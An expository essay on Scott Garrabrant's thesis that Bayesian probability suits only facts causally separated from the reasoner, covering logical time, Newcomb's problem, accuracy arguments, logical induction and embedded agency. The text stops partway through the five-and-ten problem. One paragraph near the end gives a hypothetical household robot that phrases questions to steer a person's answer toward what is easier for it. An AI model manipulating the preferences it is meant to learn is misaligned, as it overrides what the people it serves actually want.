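# Garrabrant's thesis that Bayesian probability is for facts space-like separated from the agent

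## What did Garrabrant claim, and what does "space-like separated" mean here?

Bayesian probability is a theory of how to hold uncertain beliefs. A believer gives each proposition a credence, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. These credences must obey the axioms of probability and change in a set way as evidence arrives. The theory's defenders usually present it as the right way to handle uncertainty about anything. In July 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the theory behind advanced AI), disputed that scope in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You*. Garrabrant argued that the usual reasons for using Bayesian probability cover only facts that neither feed into your thinking nor depend on it. They do not cover what you will do this evening,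 for example, because that depends on your thinking. The post is informal and contains no theorem, and Garrabrant hedged several of its steps with a "maybe" or an "I want to say".

### Credences and networks

A credence reflects what the believer knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Probability is in the Mind* with a machine that flips coins. Someone watching the machine has no reason to favour heads or tails, and so holds a credence of 0.5 in each. A robot that could see the flip clearly enough and knew enough physics might predict the result with 90% accuracy. The person and the robot have different partial information, and neither is wrong about the coin's "real" probability, because on the Bayesian view there is no such thing.

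Conditioning is the rule for changing credences when you get new evidence. Your new credence in a proposition should be your old credence in the proposition and the evidence together, divided by your old credence in the evidence. Suppose your credence in rain this afternoon is 0.3, and you know the forecaster announces rain before 80% of rainy afternoons and 20% of dry ones. Your credence that the forecaster will announce rain is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Your credence that the forecaster will announce rain and it will rain is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. When you hear the announcement, your credence in rain should therefore rise to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

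A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect facts without forming loops, and each fact depends on those pointing to it. In slides for a later talk on causality, Garrabrant uses a stock example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. To get the probability of a full description of the day, you multiply the probabilities of each fact given the facts that point to it, starting with the probability of the season, then of the sprinkler given the season, of rain given the season, and so on.

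For two facts A and B, the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B, so you can draw an arrow between them in either direction and get the same numbers. Pearl's causal reading of the arrow adds a claim about what would happen if someone interfered. Switching on the sprinkler would wet the pavement, but emptying a bucket over the pavement would not switch on the sprinkler. Garrabrant's slides explain "causal" as meaning "temporal", and the 2018 post already treats arrows as a kind of time.

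### Past, future and neither

Garrabrant asks you to picture the world as a network of this sort, with yourself as one of the nodes. Another node is in your past if you can follow arrows from it to yours, and in your future, or downstream of you, if you can follow arrows from yours to it. A node with no path to or from yours is space-like separated from you.

You observe the nodes in your past, so you know them and don't need probability. You control the nodes in your future, whether or not you want to (one of Garrabrant's examples is a sentence about your own credence). That leaves Bayesian probability for space-like separated facts, which are in neither your past nor your future. The standard argument for Bayesian probability is that anyone who breaks its rules could switch to a policy that predicts better in every possible world. This argument assumes that believing something doesn't affect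 whether it is true.

Suppose a weather forecast reaches you at breakfast. You think it over and decide whether to carry an umbrella, and that decision, together with the afternoon's rain, settles whether you get home dry. Meanwhile a coin lies on the floor of a room you will never enter. The arrows run from the forecast to you, from you to the umbrella, and from both the umbrella and the rain to staying dry. The coin has no arrows at all. (Something must also link the forecast to the rain, or there would be no point in listening to it. That link causes trouble later.)

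| Fact | Path of arrows | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast | To you | Past | You know it |
| Carrying the umbrella | From you | Future | You control it |
| Staying dry | From you, and also from the rain | Future | You partly control it |
| The coin in the other room | None | Space-like separated | You give it a credence |

Staying dry is the awkward case because it depends on both the rain and you. Garrabrant suggests, with a "maybe", breaking such facts into several nodes, some that you control and some that you do not. Here, staying dry splits easily into two nodes, whether you would stay dry with the umbrella and whether you would stay dry without it. Your decision affects neither node and only determines which one applies, so you can hold ordinary credences about both. If the probability of rain is 0.63 and the umbrella fails in one rainstorm out of twenty, your credence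 in getting home dry is about 0.97 if you carry it and 0.37 if you leave it behind.

Garrabrant accounts for everyday prediction in a similar way. Your future observations are downstream of you, but many of them are also downstream of facts space-like separated from you, such as whether it rains. Bayesian reasoning about those facts still improves your predictions of what you will see, so you can accept the thesis and still give probabilities for tomorrow's weather.

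Similarly, when you partly observe a fact, Garrabrant wants to assign the part you saw to your past and call the rest space-like separated. He warns that whether facts can really be divided this way is complicated, and connects the question to the smoking lesion, a puzzle from decision theory. In the puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, so choosing to smoke seems to be evidence that you are at risk of cancer. According to the "tickle defense", the lesion works through an urge that you can notice in yourself, and once you have noticed it, the choice itself is no further evidence. This defense works only if the urge is a cleanly observable part of the lesion's influence, just as Garrabrant's division works only if every partly observed fact has a cleanly observable part.

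Finally, Garrabrant writes that you do not know the things in your future, but then doubts whether it makes sense to speak of knowing or not knowing what you control. Doing so may be a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a word. If so, asking for your credence that you will take the umbrella makes no sense while you are still deciding whether to take it.

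### Logical time

The term comes from relativity, where two events are space-like separated if not even light could get from one to the other. Garrabrant also classes facts as earlier, later or neither, but he orders them by which ones a computation depends on, not by when they happen. He calls this logical time. If you worked out the value of every node in the universe one at a time, you would need the forecast before your decision, and your decision before the umbrella. You could work out the coin before or after your decision, because neither affects the other.

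Garrabrant uses "space-like separated" more loosely than physicists do. A past event might as well be space-like separated from you, in this usage, if it made no difference to the algorithm you run or the observations you get. The coin in the other room can meet that condition even though it may have landed hours ago and only a few metres away, which puts it in your past in the physicist's sense.

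Logical time can also include things that never happen. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) gives the example of a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays out the consequences mentally, loses the imagined game and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game is never played on a board, but it is logically earlier than the real one because the real one depends on its outcome. Abram Demski, the post's author and a colleague of Garrabrant's, credits the idea to Garrabrant's post and to a conference call. He describes it as an intuition pump and asks readers not to take it too seriously.

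Newcomb's problem shows how much the two kinds of time can differ. A predictor puts $1,000 in an open box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in a closed one. You may take both boxes or only the closed one, and the predictor has put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open one. The predictor makes its prediction before you choose. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) points out that the philosopher Robert Nozick excluded backward causation from the problem by requiring only that the predictions be highly accurate.

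If the arrows stand for physical causation, your decision does not affect the prediction, and the prediction does not affect your decision because you have not seen it. The prediction is then space-like separated from you in Garrabrant's sense, and you can hold a fixed credence that the million is there. Whatever that credence is, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the rule behind the logical reading, which is to choose as though you controlled the logical output of the abstract computation you are running. If the predictor ran or modelled that computation, the output affects both the prediction and what you do, so the prediction is downstream of your choice even though it happened first. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box brings $990,000 on average and taking both brings $11,000.

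So how a fact is classified, and therefore how you should treat it, can depend on which network you draw, and the post gives no procedure for drawing it. Sometimes the classification is unclear even on the logical reading, as in Parfit's Hitchhiker, another case that abramdemski discusses. A driver will rescue you from the desert only if your face shows that you will pay once you reach town. The driver judges by experience with other people, and the judgment is reliable because of a general fact about faces and behaviour that is logically earlier than both of you. Here the driver's prediction and your payment look like two effects of a common source, and it is much less clear that the prediction is downstream of your choice.

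Two agents who try to predict each other raise a different difficulty, since each is trying to be logically later than the other. A Bayesian network by definition cannot contain such a loop, but Demski leaves open whether logical time can.

The networks are also poorly suited to facts that fully determine one another, which are common in computations. In the 2021 AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant said that the part of Pearl's framework he likes best has no real place for variables that determine one another, wholly or in part, and that where Pearl does allow them, inferring causes from statistical data works much less well. Garrabrant was explaining his later work, but the limitation applies equally to the picture in the 2018 post.

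### Detectives, covered coins and a coin of unknown bias

In the comments, ksvanhorn called the post "completely wrong at all levels" (*All of ksvanhorn's Comments + Replies*). Several of ksvanhorn's objections concern the definition. If we knew everything in our past, ksvanhorn wrote, detectives and historians would have no work. And if someone flips a coin in front of you and covers it just before it lands, you have seen the flip but not the outcome, even though the outcome is in your past.

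These cases count against the thesis if "past" has its ordinary meaning, but Garrabrant gave it a different one. The detective has observed only a footprint and a witness statement. Anything about the crime that left no trace in those observations counts as space-like separated, as does the face of the covered coin, so Garrabrant too would use probability for both. The drawback of this reply is that it makes "you know the things in your past" nearly true by definition, which another commenter suggested was Garrabrant's intention.

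ksvanhorn objected from the other direction that most things in the future have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. For example, the Sun will expand and engulf the Earth on the same date whatever we think about it. That is correct, and the definition implies it too. No arrow runs from you to the Sun's expansion, so the expansion is space-like separated from you even though it is billions of years away.

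A coin of unknown bias is harder to accommodate. Suppose the coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. *Bayes' Ball Statistics* describes how Thomas Bayes pictured such a quantity, as the resting place of a ball thrown onto a table and equally likely to stop anywhere on it. You watch ten flips and see seven heads. Your credence in each possible bias p becomes proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³, and the expected bias is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 2/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. This is a standard use of Bayesian probability. Yet the bias affects the flips and the flips affect you, so a path of arrows runs from the bias to you. By the definition, the bias is therefore in your past and you ought to know it.

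You can't split the bias here into a part you saw and a part you didn't. You can think of each flip as comparing the bias with a fresh random number between 0 and 1, with heads whenever the random number is smaller. If you see seven heads in ten flips, you learn that seven of the ten random numbers were below the bias. That is information about the bias and the random numbers jointly, so it doesn't isolate any part of the bias.

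In a reply to ksvanhorn, a writer who is evidently Garrabrant (he refers to "my Bayes' net") concedes the point with an example of this kind. He agrees that he cannot cleanly separate the things in his past that he knows from those he does not, and adds that the flips should come after the bias in the network.

One could try to avoid this problem by reversing the arrow, so that it runs from the flips to the bias. The probabilities can stay the same if one also adds arrows among the flips, because each result now bears directly on the next. The bias would then have no path to you and would count as space-like separated. But the arrows would no longer describe causes, since turning a coin over on the table doesn't change how it is weighted. The thesis needs causal arrows to separate the facts you control from the facts you only learn about. If arrows could be reversed freely, one could run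 an arrow from staying dry to the umbrella and another from the umbrella to you, which would turn the outcome of your own decision into something you observe.

The umbrella example has the same problem. The state of the atmosphere that morning affects both the forecast and the rain. It is upstream of you because it affects you through the forecast, but you do not know it. Such cases are common, since most evidence is an effect of the thing one wants to know about. The obvious repair is to drop the claim that you know whatever is upstream of you and to allow credences there as well. Garrabrant's reason for withholding probability from the facts you control does not apply to the coin's bias or the morning's air pressure, because neither changes with what you believe about it.

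## Why might the usual arguments for probability fail when belief affects the facts?

Garrabrant relies on the argument that anyone who breaks the rules of probability could predict better in every possible world. The complete class theorem from statistics makes this argument precise, as Abram Demski explained in *Complete Class*. Demski prefers it to the better-known Dutch book arguments, which show that a person whose credences break the probability axioms would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That person might never be offered those bets, whereas the complete class theorem concerns decisions the person really faces and rules out a way of deciding only when a better one is available.

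### The complete class theorem

Suppose the world can be in finitely many states and you can take finitely many actions. You know how bad each action would be in each state, which a loss function expresses as a number, and are unsure only which state is real. A decision rule picks an action for each observation you might make, possibly at random. One rule is a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule is a Pareto improvement on it.

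According to the theorem, a rule is admissible if and only if it has the lowest expected loss under some assignment of probabilities to the states. Someone who never passes up a Pareto improvement therefore acts like a Bayesian, even without using probabilities.

A Bayesian rule is admissible if it has the lowest expected loss under probabilities that are all above zero. A Pareto improvement on it would lower the loss in some state and raise it in none, so its expected loss would be lower still, which is impossible.

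To show why admissible rules are Bayesian, Demski uses an example with two states, counted in gains instead of losses. One option is worth (2, 2), meaning 2 in either state. The others are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). No Bayesian would choose (2, 2), because whatever the probabilities of the two states, one of the other options is worth at least 5.5 on average. Neither of them is a Pareto improvement on (2, 2), since each does worse in one state. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 5.5 on average in each state, which is a Pareto improvement.

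The general proof is geometric. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its losses in the different states. Because you can randomise between any two rules, the achievable points form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If your rule is admissible, no achievable point lies in the region of Pareto improvements on it. That region is also convex, and a flat surface (a hyperplane, or a line if there are two states) can separate any two convex sets that don't overlap. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives a weight for each state. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are probabilities under which your rule has the lowest expected loss. In the example, the line from (1, 10) to (10, 1) gives each state a probability of 1/2. Someone who takes (1, 10) without randomising acts as if they gave a probability of at least 1/2 to the state where their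 loss is 1.

This argument for probability seems circular, because its noisy observations and random choices already assume probabilities. Demski treats the noise as part of the state, so a world where it is zero degrees and the thermometer reads one degree is a different world from one where the thermometer is right. He also sketches a way to make the coin tosses behind the random choices part of the world.

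### Where belief breaks the argument

The mixture beats (2, 2) by 3.5 in each state. That is a reason to switch only if switching doesn't change the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* uses a driving test to show what can go wrong. You dislike practising, so passing is worth 15 to you without practice and 10 with it, and failing is worth 7 without practice and 2 with it. Not practising is better by 5 whether you pass or fail. But you will pass if you practise and fail if you don't, so practising gets you 10 and not practising gets you 7.

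To apply the theorem to belief, we can treat credences as the actions and squared error as the loss. Squared error is the sum, over all propositions, of the squared difference between your credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). It is a proper scoring rule, which means you minimize your expected loss by reporting your true credence, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome.

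Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that it will rain and a credence of 1 that it won't. You lose 1.25 if it rains and 0.25 if it stays dry. If you moved to 1/4 and 3/4, which are coherent, you would lose 0.125 less either way. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with which you would lose less in every possible world.

The sentence X = "you assign X a probability below 1/2" can take the place of the rain. It is Garrabrant's example of something you control without wanting to.

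| Credence in the statement and in its negation | Loss if the statement is true | Loss if it is false | Loss when the statement is X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 (X is false) |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 (X is true) |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (X is false) |

Changing the credences from 1/2 and 1 to 1/4 and 3/4 raises the loss from 0.25 to 1.125, because a credence of 1/4 in X makes X true. The change still looks like an improvement in both middle columns.

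Every coherent pair of credences has a loss of at least 0.5. If your credence in X is x and your credence in not-X is 1 − x, your loss is 2(1 − x)² when x is below 1/2, because X is then true, and 2x² otherwise. If your credences don't have to be coherent, you can set x to 1/2, which makes X false, and set your credence in not-X to 1. Your loss is then 0.25, all of it from your credence in X, and no pair of credences does better.

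The philosopher Michael Caie made this kind of argument in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), concluding that it can be rational to have credences that break the probability axioms. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore rejects the response that such arguments are just a trick of self-reference. Her thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), gives a case with the same structure but no self-referential sentences. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is no good at acting. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

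The same problem can arise in prediction games. At Center for Applied Rationality workshops, the organisers of a prediction market game told players that their best strategy was always to write down their true probability. That advice fails for a market on "the last bet on this prediction market will be under 50%". Under squared error, the last player does best by betting exactly 50%, even though the player then knows that the statement is false.

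### Replies to Caie

Caie proposes judging credences by how accurate they would be if you held them. Campbell-Moore shows that in some cases this would also require a rational person to have negative credences, to be wrong about their own credences, or to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences. She therefore rejects the proposal and suggests judging possible credences from the standpoint of the credences you already have.

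Jennifer Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, objects with a case in which a belief can make itself true. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose that conditioning on this news leaves you with a credence of 1/2. That credence will be off by 1/2 whether or not you do the handstand, whereas a credence of 1 or 0 would be exactly right. If all that counts is how accurate you end up, you must become certain of either success or failure, and it doesn't matter which. Carr thinks rational belief should match the world rather than change the world to fit it. Since the teacher's information favours neither outcome, she thinks it must at least be permissible to stay unsure.

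Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reach a similar view by separating the state of having certain credences from the act of adopting them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the notes. Credences are like the notes in that they are good so far as they fit the world, and get no credit for making the world fit them. On this view, you should rate possible credences by your present opinion of how the world is, ignoring any effects of holding them. The pair 1/2 and 1 is then never best for X, because 1/4 and 3/4 is closer to the truth whether X is true or false.

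Carr accepts this way of rating credences but insists that it has a drawback, which is that it scores credences in worlds where nobody holds them. The pair 1/4 and 3/4 gets a good score for the case in which X is false, though that case can't arise if you hold the pair. So one can no longer defend coherence by saying that it brings you closer to the truth, since you may know for certain that it won't. In another of her examples, you think it as likely as not that you will have a particular credence this evening. When the time comes, you could be certain about it and right. But this way of rating credences favours a credence of 1/2, with an expected loss of 0.25, over certainty, with an expected loss of 0.5, because it counts worlds in which the certainty would be misplaced. Carr concludes that rationality doesn't require us to aim at true belief, and that the rules of coherence need some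 other justification, which nobody has yet given.

That helps Garrabrant more than it hurts him, because his claim was about the reasons for using probability, and Carr keeps the rules while giving up this reason for them. Some defenders of the accuracy argument concede even more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who will make a proposition true if you give it a credence of 0.99 and its negation 0.005, and will otherwise arrange the facts to make you rather inaccurate. James Joyce, who introduced the accuracy argument in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew agree that only this incoherent pair escapes the charge of irrationality. They accept that the argument supports coherence only where your credences don't influence the facts, which is close to Garrabrant's thesis, though narrower.

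### Influence by belief and influence by action

Garrabrant's argument is narrower than his conclusion, because it concerns facts that your beliefs affect, while the conclusion covers everything downstream of you. For example, whether a lamp lights is downstream of you if you can switch it on, but believing that it will light doesn't light it.

Standard decision theory has dealt with such cases for decades. As Konek and Levinstein point out, the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory applies only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on what you do. Suppose light is worth 10 to you, the effort of pressing the switch is worth −1, and you are 90% sure that the bulb works. If you take "lit" and "dark" as the states, not pressing is better by 1 in each of them, so you would never press the switch. Evidential decision theory avoids this by using the probability of each state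 given the act. The lamp has a 0.9 chance of being lit if you press the switch and none if you don't, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the lamp would light if you pressed, which gives the same answer here.

Alternatively, you can choose states your act doesn't affect. Pressing is worth 9 if the bulb works and −1 if it is dead, so the average is again 8. The complete class theorem applies to these states unchanged, because the loss function already covers what each act would cause in each state. Garrabrant's suggestion for facts you partly control does the same thing by splitting staying dry into what would happen with the umbrella and what would happen without it.

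One could defend the wider conclusion by arguing that the agent is a single node in Garrabrant's network, whose outputs include both beliefs and acts, and that beliefs influence acts. If you were only 5% sure that the bulb worked, you would not get up to press the switch, and the lamp would stay dark. But in this case belief affects the lamp only through the act. Once it is settled whether you press the switch, your credences make no further difference, so ordinary probabilities conditional on the act are safe. They leave out your credence that you will press the switch, the kind of credence that Garrabrant suspected of being a type error.

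The same treatment doesn't work for X. If you count holding a credence as the act, you know whether X is true given each act, so you have nothing to be uncertain about. You can only pick the credences with the lowest loss, which are Caie's incoherent pair.

A more recent theorem also allows actions, but not beliefs, to affect the facts. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, posted in April 2026, concerns agents who choose between actions only by their lotteries, meaning the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. If such an agent would always choose a successor that gets the same results as it would itself, it must maximise expected utility. The proof again uses a separating hyperplane. But the lotteries are given in advance, and the chance of each situation the successor might face doesn't depend on which successor the agent picks. No outcome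 can depend on a credence, so the theorem has no bearing on X. The post suggests extending the result to thinking, by treating choosing a thought as choosing a successor, but notes that the independence assumption may not suit real thought.

### Cox's theorem and models of the agent

Some arguments for probability don't compare how well different beliefs would do in a fixed world. ksvanhorn, the commenter who rejected Garrabrant's post outright, relied on Cox's theorem, which shows that probability is the only way to extend ordinary propositional logic to uncertainty, given certain assumptions about the extension. ksvanhorn wrote that none of the derivations of this kind refers to time, and they don't refer to influence either. This is a fair objection to Garrabrant's talk of "the standard justifications", because Cox's theorem is a well-known justification.

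However, Cox's theorem only constrains how your credences fit together, and even that constraint causes trouble with X. Suppose your credences are coherent and you know what they are. If your credence in X is below 1/2, you know X is true, so your credence should be 1. If it is 1/2 or more, you know X is false, so it should be 0. Campbell-Moore describes this as a conflict between the probability axioms and introspection, the principle that you are certain of your own credences. Someone who follows Cox can keep the axioms only by giving up full knowledge of their own credences.

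ksvanhorn also suggested that Bayesians can handle any case where beliefs affect the facts by including the agent in the probability model. This works well from outside. A friend who is 70% sure that your credence in X is below 1/2 should have a credence of 0.7 in X, and nothing the friend believes will change whether X is true. If you model yourself, your credence in X must likewise equal your credence that your credence in X is below 1/2. You could set both to 1/2. But then you are unsure whether your credence is below 1/2 when it is in fact exactly 1/2. The model is consistent, and it still doesn't tell you what to believe once you notice what you believe.

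### A coin with no single probability

The LessWrong commenter cousin_it doubted the thesis, arguing that even a space-like separated fact may have no single right probability. His example was the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. The problem is to decide how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed tails.

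Suppose Sleeping Beauty can buy a ticket at each waking that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to about 67 cents, because she buys two winning tickets if the coin landed tails. If only one ticket counts however often she wakes, she should pay no more than 50 cents. Her waking doesn't affect the coin, yet she acts as if the probability of tails were 2/3 or 1/2 depending on what she values. cousin_it therefore preferred to drop probabilities and use only a utility function over combined outcomes, which here include everything that happens across both wakings.

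Demski observes in *Complete Class* that the proof of the complete class theorem doesn't depend on the states being possible worlds. If you read them as people, the same weights measure how much each person counts in a group decision. So the weights may reflect both how likely each state is and how much you care about what happens in it.

Demski replied to cousin_it that the disagreement didn't matter for Garrabrant's argument. Whether you speak of probabilities, of how much you care about each possibility, or only of utilities, you still seem to rely on Pareto improvements, and Garrabrant claims that arguments based on them don't apply once you properly account for what you control. Demski wasn't sure that this claim made sense. He thought it depended on whether the complete class theorem can work in a logical setting, where sentences may refer to themselves.

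## How does the thesis bear on logical induction and embedded agency?

Garrabrant ended the 2018 post by claiming that logical inductors, a kind of reasoning algorithm he and four colleagues had introduced two years earlier, "do not feel entirely Bayesian." He suggested that the reason might be sentences like X, which is true exactly when you give it a credence below 1/2. We can check this suggestion because mathematicians have worked out how a logical inductor responds to such sentences.

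### Prices for sentences

Logical induction deals with uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. For example, arithmetic determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but you probably haven't done the calculation. But the probability axioms require at least as much credence in a statement as in anything that implies it, and 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every other truth of arithmetic. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

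Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat credences as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.3 is an offer to buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Each day goes as follows:

1. A theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences.
2. The reasoner sets a price for each sentence.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at those prices. The size of a trader's order must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a purchase into a sale.
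4. Each trader's holdings get a value under every assignment of true and false that fits what the prover has proved so far.

A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

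The sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents" shows why traders must be continuous. A discontinuous trader could buy a share at any price below 80 cents and sell one at any other price. If it buys, the sentence is true and it gains more than 20 cents. If it sells, the sentence is false and it keeps at least 80 cents. A continuous trader can't profit at every price this way, because somewhere between buying and selling there is a price at which it does neither.

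The algorithm combines the traders into one and looks for prices that a certain adjustment would leave unchanged. The adjustment raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm gets close enough to them that the trades of day n earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to at most $1 over all days.

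The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees concern the long run, but it remains a standard theoretical answer to logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), for example, presents it as a way for a program to form credences about what another program will do before it can prove anything.

### The 80-cent sentence

Two theorems describe what a logical inductor believes about its own prices. For the first, which concerns self-knowledge, suppose an efficient rule picks a sentence and a range of prices for each day. In the long run, the inductor is almost certain that the sentence's price that day is inside the range if it is inside by some margin, and almost certain that it is outside if it is outside by that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero over time. The theorem doesn't cover prices closer to an endpoint of the range than the margin.

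The second theorem concerns paradoxes. Each day n has its own sentence, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the price on day n of that day's sentence converges to 80 cents. The same holds for any rational threshold between $0 and $1.

Suppose instead that the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy on those days, and every share would pay $1 because the price was below 80 cents. The trader would gain at least 25 cents per share, so its total profit would grow without limit. If the price were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling shares that turn out to be worthless. The same reasoning rules out any other lasting gap between the price and 80 cents.

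The price can't settle just below 80 cents every day either. Every sentence would then be true, and a trader who bought one share a day would gain about 20 cents on each. So the price must be below 80 cents on some days and not on others, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict, with each sentence looking 80% likely to be true. A buyer then gains about 20 cents four times in five and loses about 80 cents otherwise, and so breaks even on average.

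A logical inductor avoids the conflict between the probability axioms and full knowledge of one's own credences because it estimates its own price very accurately, but not accurately enough to determine whether the price is above or below 80 cents.

This also makes the inductor less accurate than it could be. A credence just below 0.8 every day would make every sentence true, with a squared error of about 0.04. If the sentences are true on only 80% of days, the average error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The inductor has the larger error because the more accurate prices would be exploitable. So unlike the argument from Pareto improvements, the ban on exploitation still provides a definite standard for credences when they affect the facts.

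### Why logical inductors seem un-Bayesian

On X itself, a logical inductor nearly obeys the probability axioms, since its prices for X and not-X both approach 50 cents. It can't adopt Caie's more accurate pair, 1/2 and 1, because a trader would sell both shares for $1.50 and pay out only $1.

Garrabrant's suggestion does better with beliefs about future beliefs. Normally, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a credence of 0.5, its credence on that supposition is about 0.5. The sentence "my future price for this sentence will be below 50 cents" is an exception. If the inductor supposes that the future price is exactly 50 cents, it gives the sentence a credence near 0, but if it supposes only that the price is extremely close to 50 cents, it gives about 0.5. This exception comes from a sentence about the reasoner's own credences, but a Bayesian who could describe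 their own future credences would need the same exception.

Logical inductors depart from Bayesian practice most clearly in ways that don't involve self-reference. One is that a logical inductor's credences are only approximately coherent on any given day. Early on, it might give high credences to two incompatible claims about a program's output. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) show in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that these credences converge and are coherent in the limit. A Bayesian's credences must be coherent from the start. This departure occurs even for facts for which Garrabrant recommends Bayesian probability, such as the digits of π, which don't depend on what anyone believes about them.

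The other is that a logical inductor changes its credences by computing, with no new observation to condition on. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) defends such changes, drawing on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The Dutch book argument that you must change your credences by conditioning assumes that the bookmaker knows how you will respond to the evidence. If you don't know that yourself, a loss shows only that the bookmaker knew more than you did. Demski's example is someone who sees a convincing proof of P = NP, a conjecture most experts think is false, and would have to think carefully before knowing what to believe.

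Such changes still have to meet some conditions. Your present credence must equal the expected value of your future credence, and your credences must eventually settle down. Bayesians can fail the second condition. Suppose a coin is fair, but you are certain that it lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and you think the two equally likely. Whenever you have seen equally many heads and tails, your credence in each hypothesis is back at 1/2, and the next flip moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. This happens infinitely often, so your credences never settle down. A logical inductor's credences can't swing like this forever, because a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high.

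So self-reference is at most one reason logical inductors seem un-Bayesian, and they would seem so even without it. Garrabrant's thesis has a weaker connection to Demski's argument, in that your future credences are themselves downstream of you. The argument for conditioning is less convincing when you can't predict your own thinking.

### An agent inside its own map

The thesis belongs to a wider research programme. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters in *Embedded Agency*, a survey that began as a series of posts in 2018. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a screen and a controller. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so she must reason about herself too, and she is too small to hold a complete model of the world. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, although real agents are like Emmy.

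"Embedded Agency" gives an example that works like X but has no self-referring sentence. You have to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will see your map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. Any map you draw will be wrong, even though the road could have followed the route it shows. Ordinary map-making relies on the land staying the same whichever map you draw, just as the Pareto argument relies on the facts staying the same whatever you believe.

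A commenter on the 2018 post linked the thesis to his own work on "rigging", in which a learning system influences the answer it is supposed to learn. Suppose a household robot must find out whether you want tea or coffee, and can phrase the question so that you choose whichever is easier to make. Your answer is then causally downstream of the robot, so the robot would be mistaken to treat it as evidence about a fixed preference.

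Randomness is one way to avoid this problem. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects to be predicted can play each move with probability 1/3. Reflective oracles apply the same idea to computation. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that a program can use to check whether another program, or the program itself, outputs 1 with probability above or below a given number, even if the program being checked also uses the oracle. Suppose a program checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2, and answering yes or no with equal probability makes the program output 1 exactly half the time.

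### Five dollars or ten

The umbrella and lamp examples suggested that you can handle facts downstream of your acts by using probabilities conditional on each act. The five-and-ten problem shows how that can fail. You can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and you care only about money. Suppose you know yourself well enough to be certain that you will take the $10. The probability of getting some amount given that you take the $5 is the probability of taking the $5 and getting that amount, divided by the probability of taking the $5. Both probabilities are 0, so the ratio is 0/0 and the expected value of taking the $5 is undefined.

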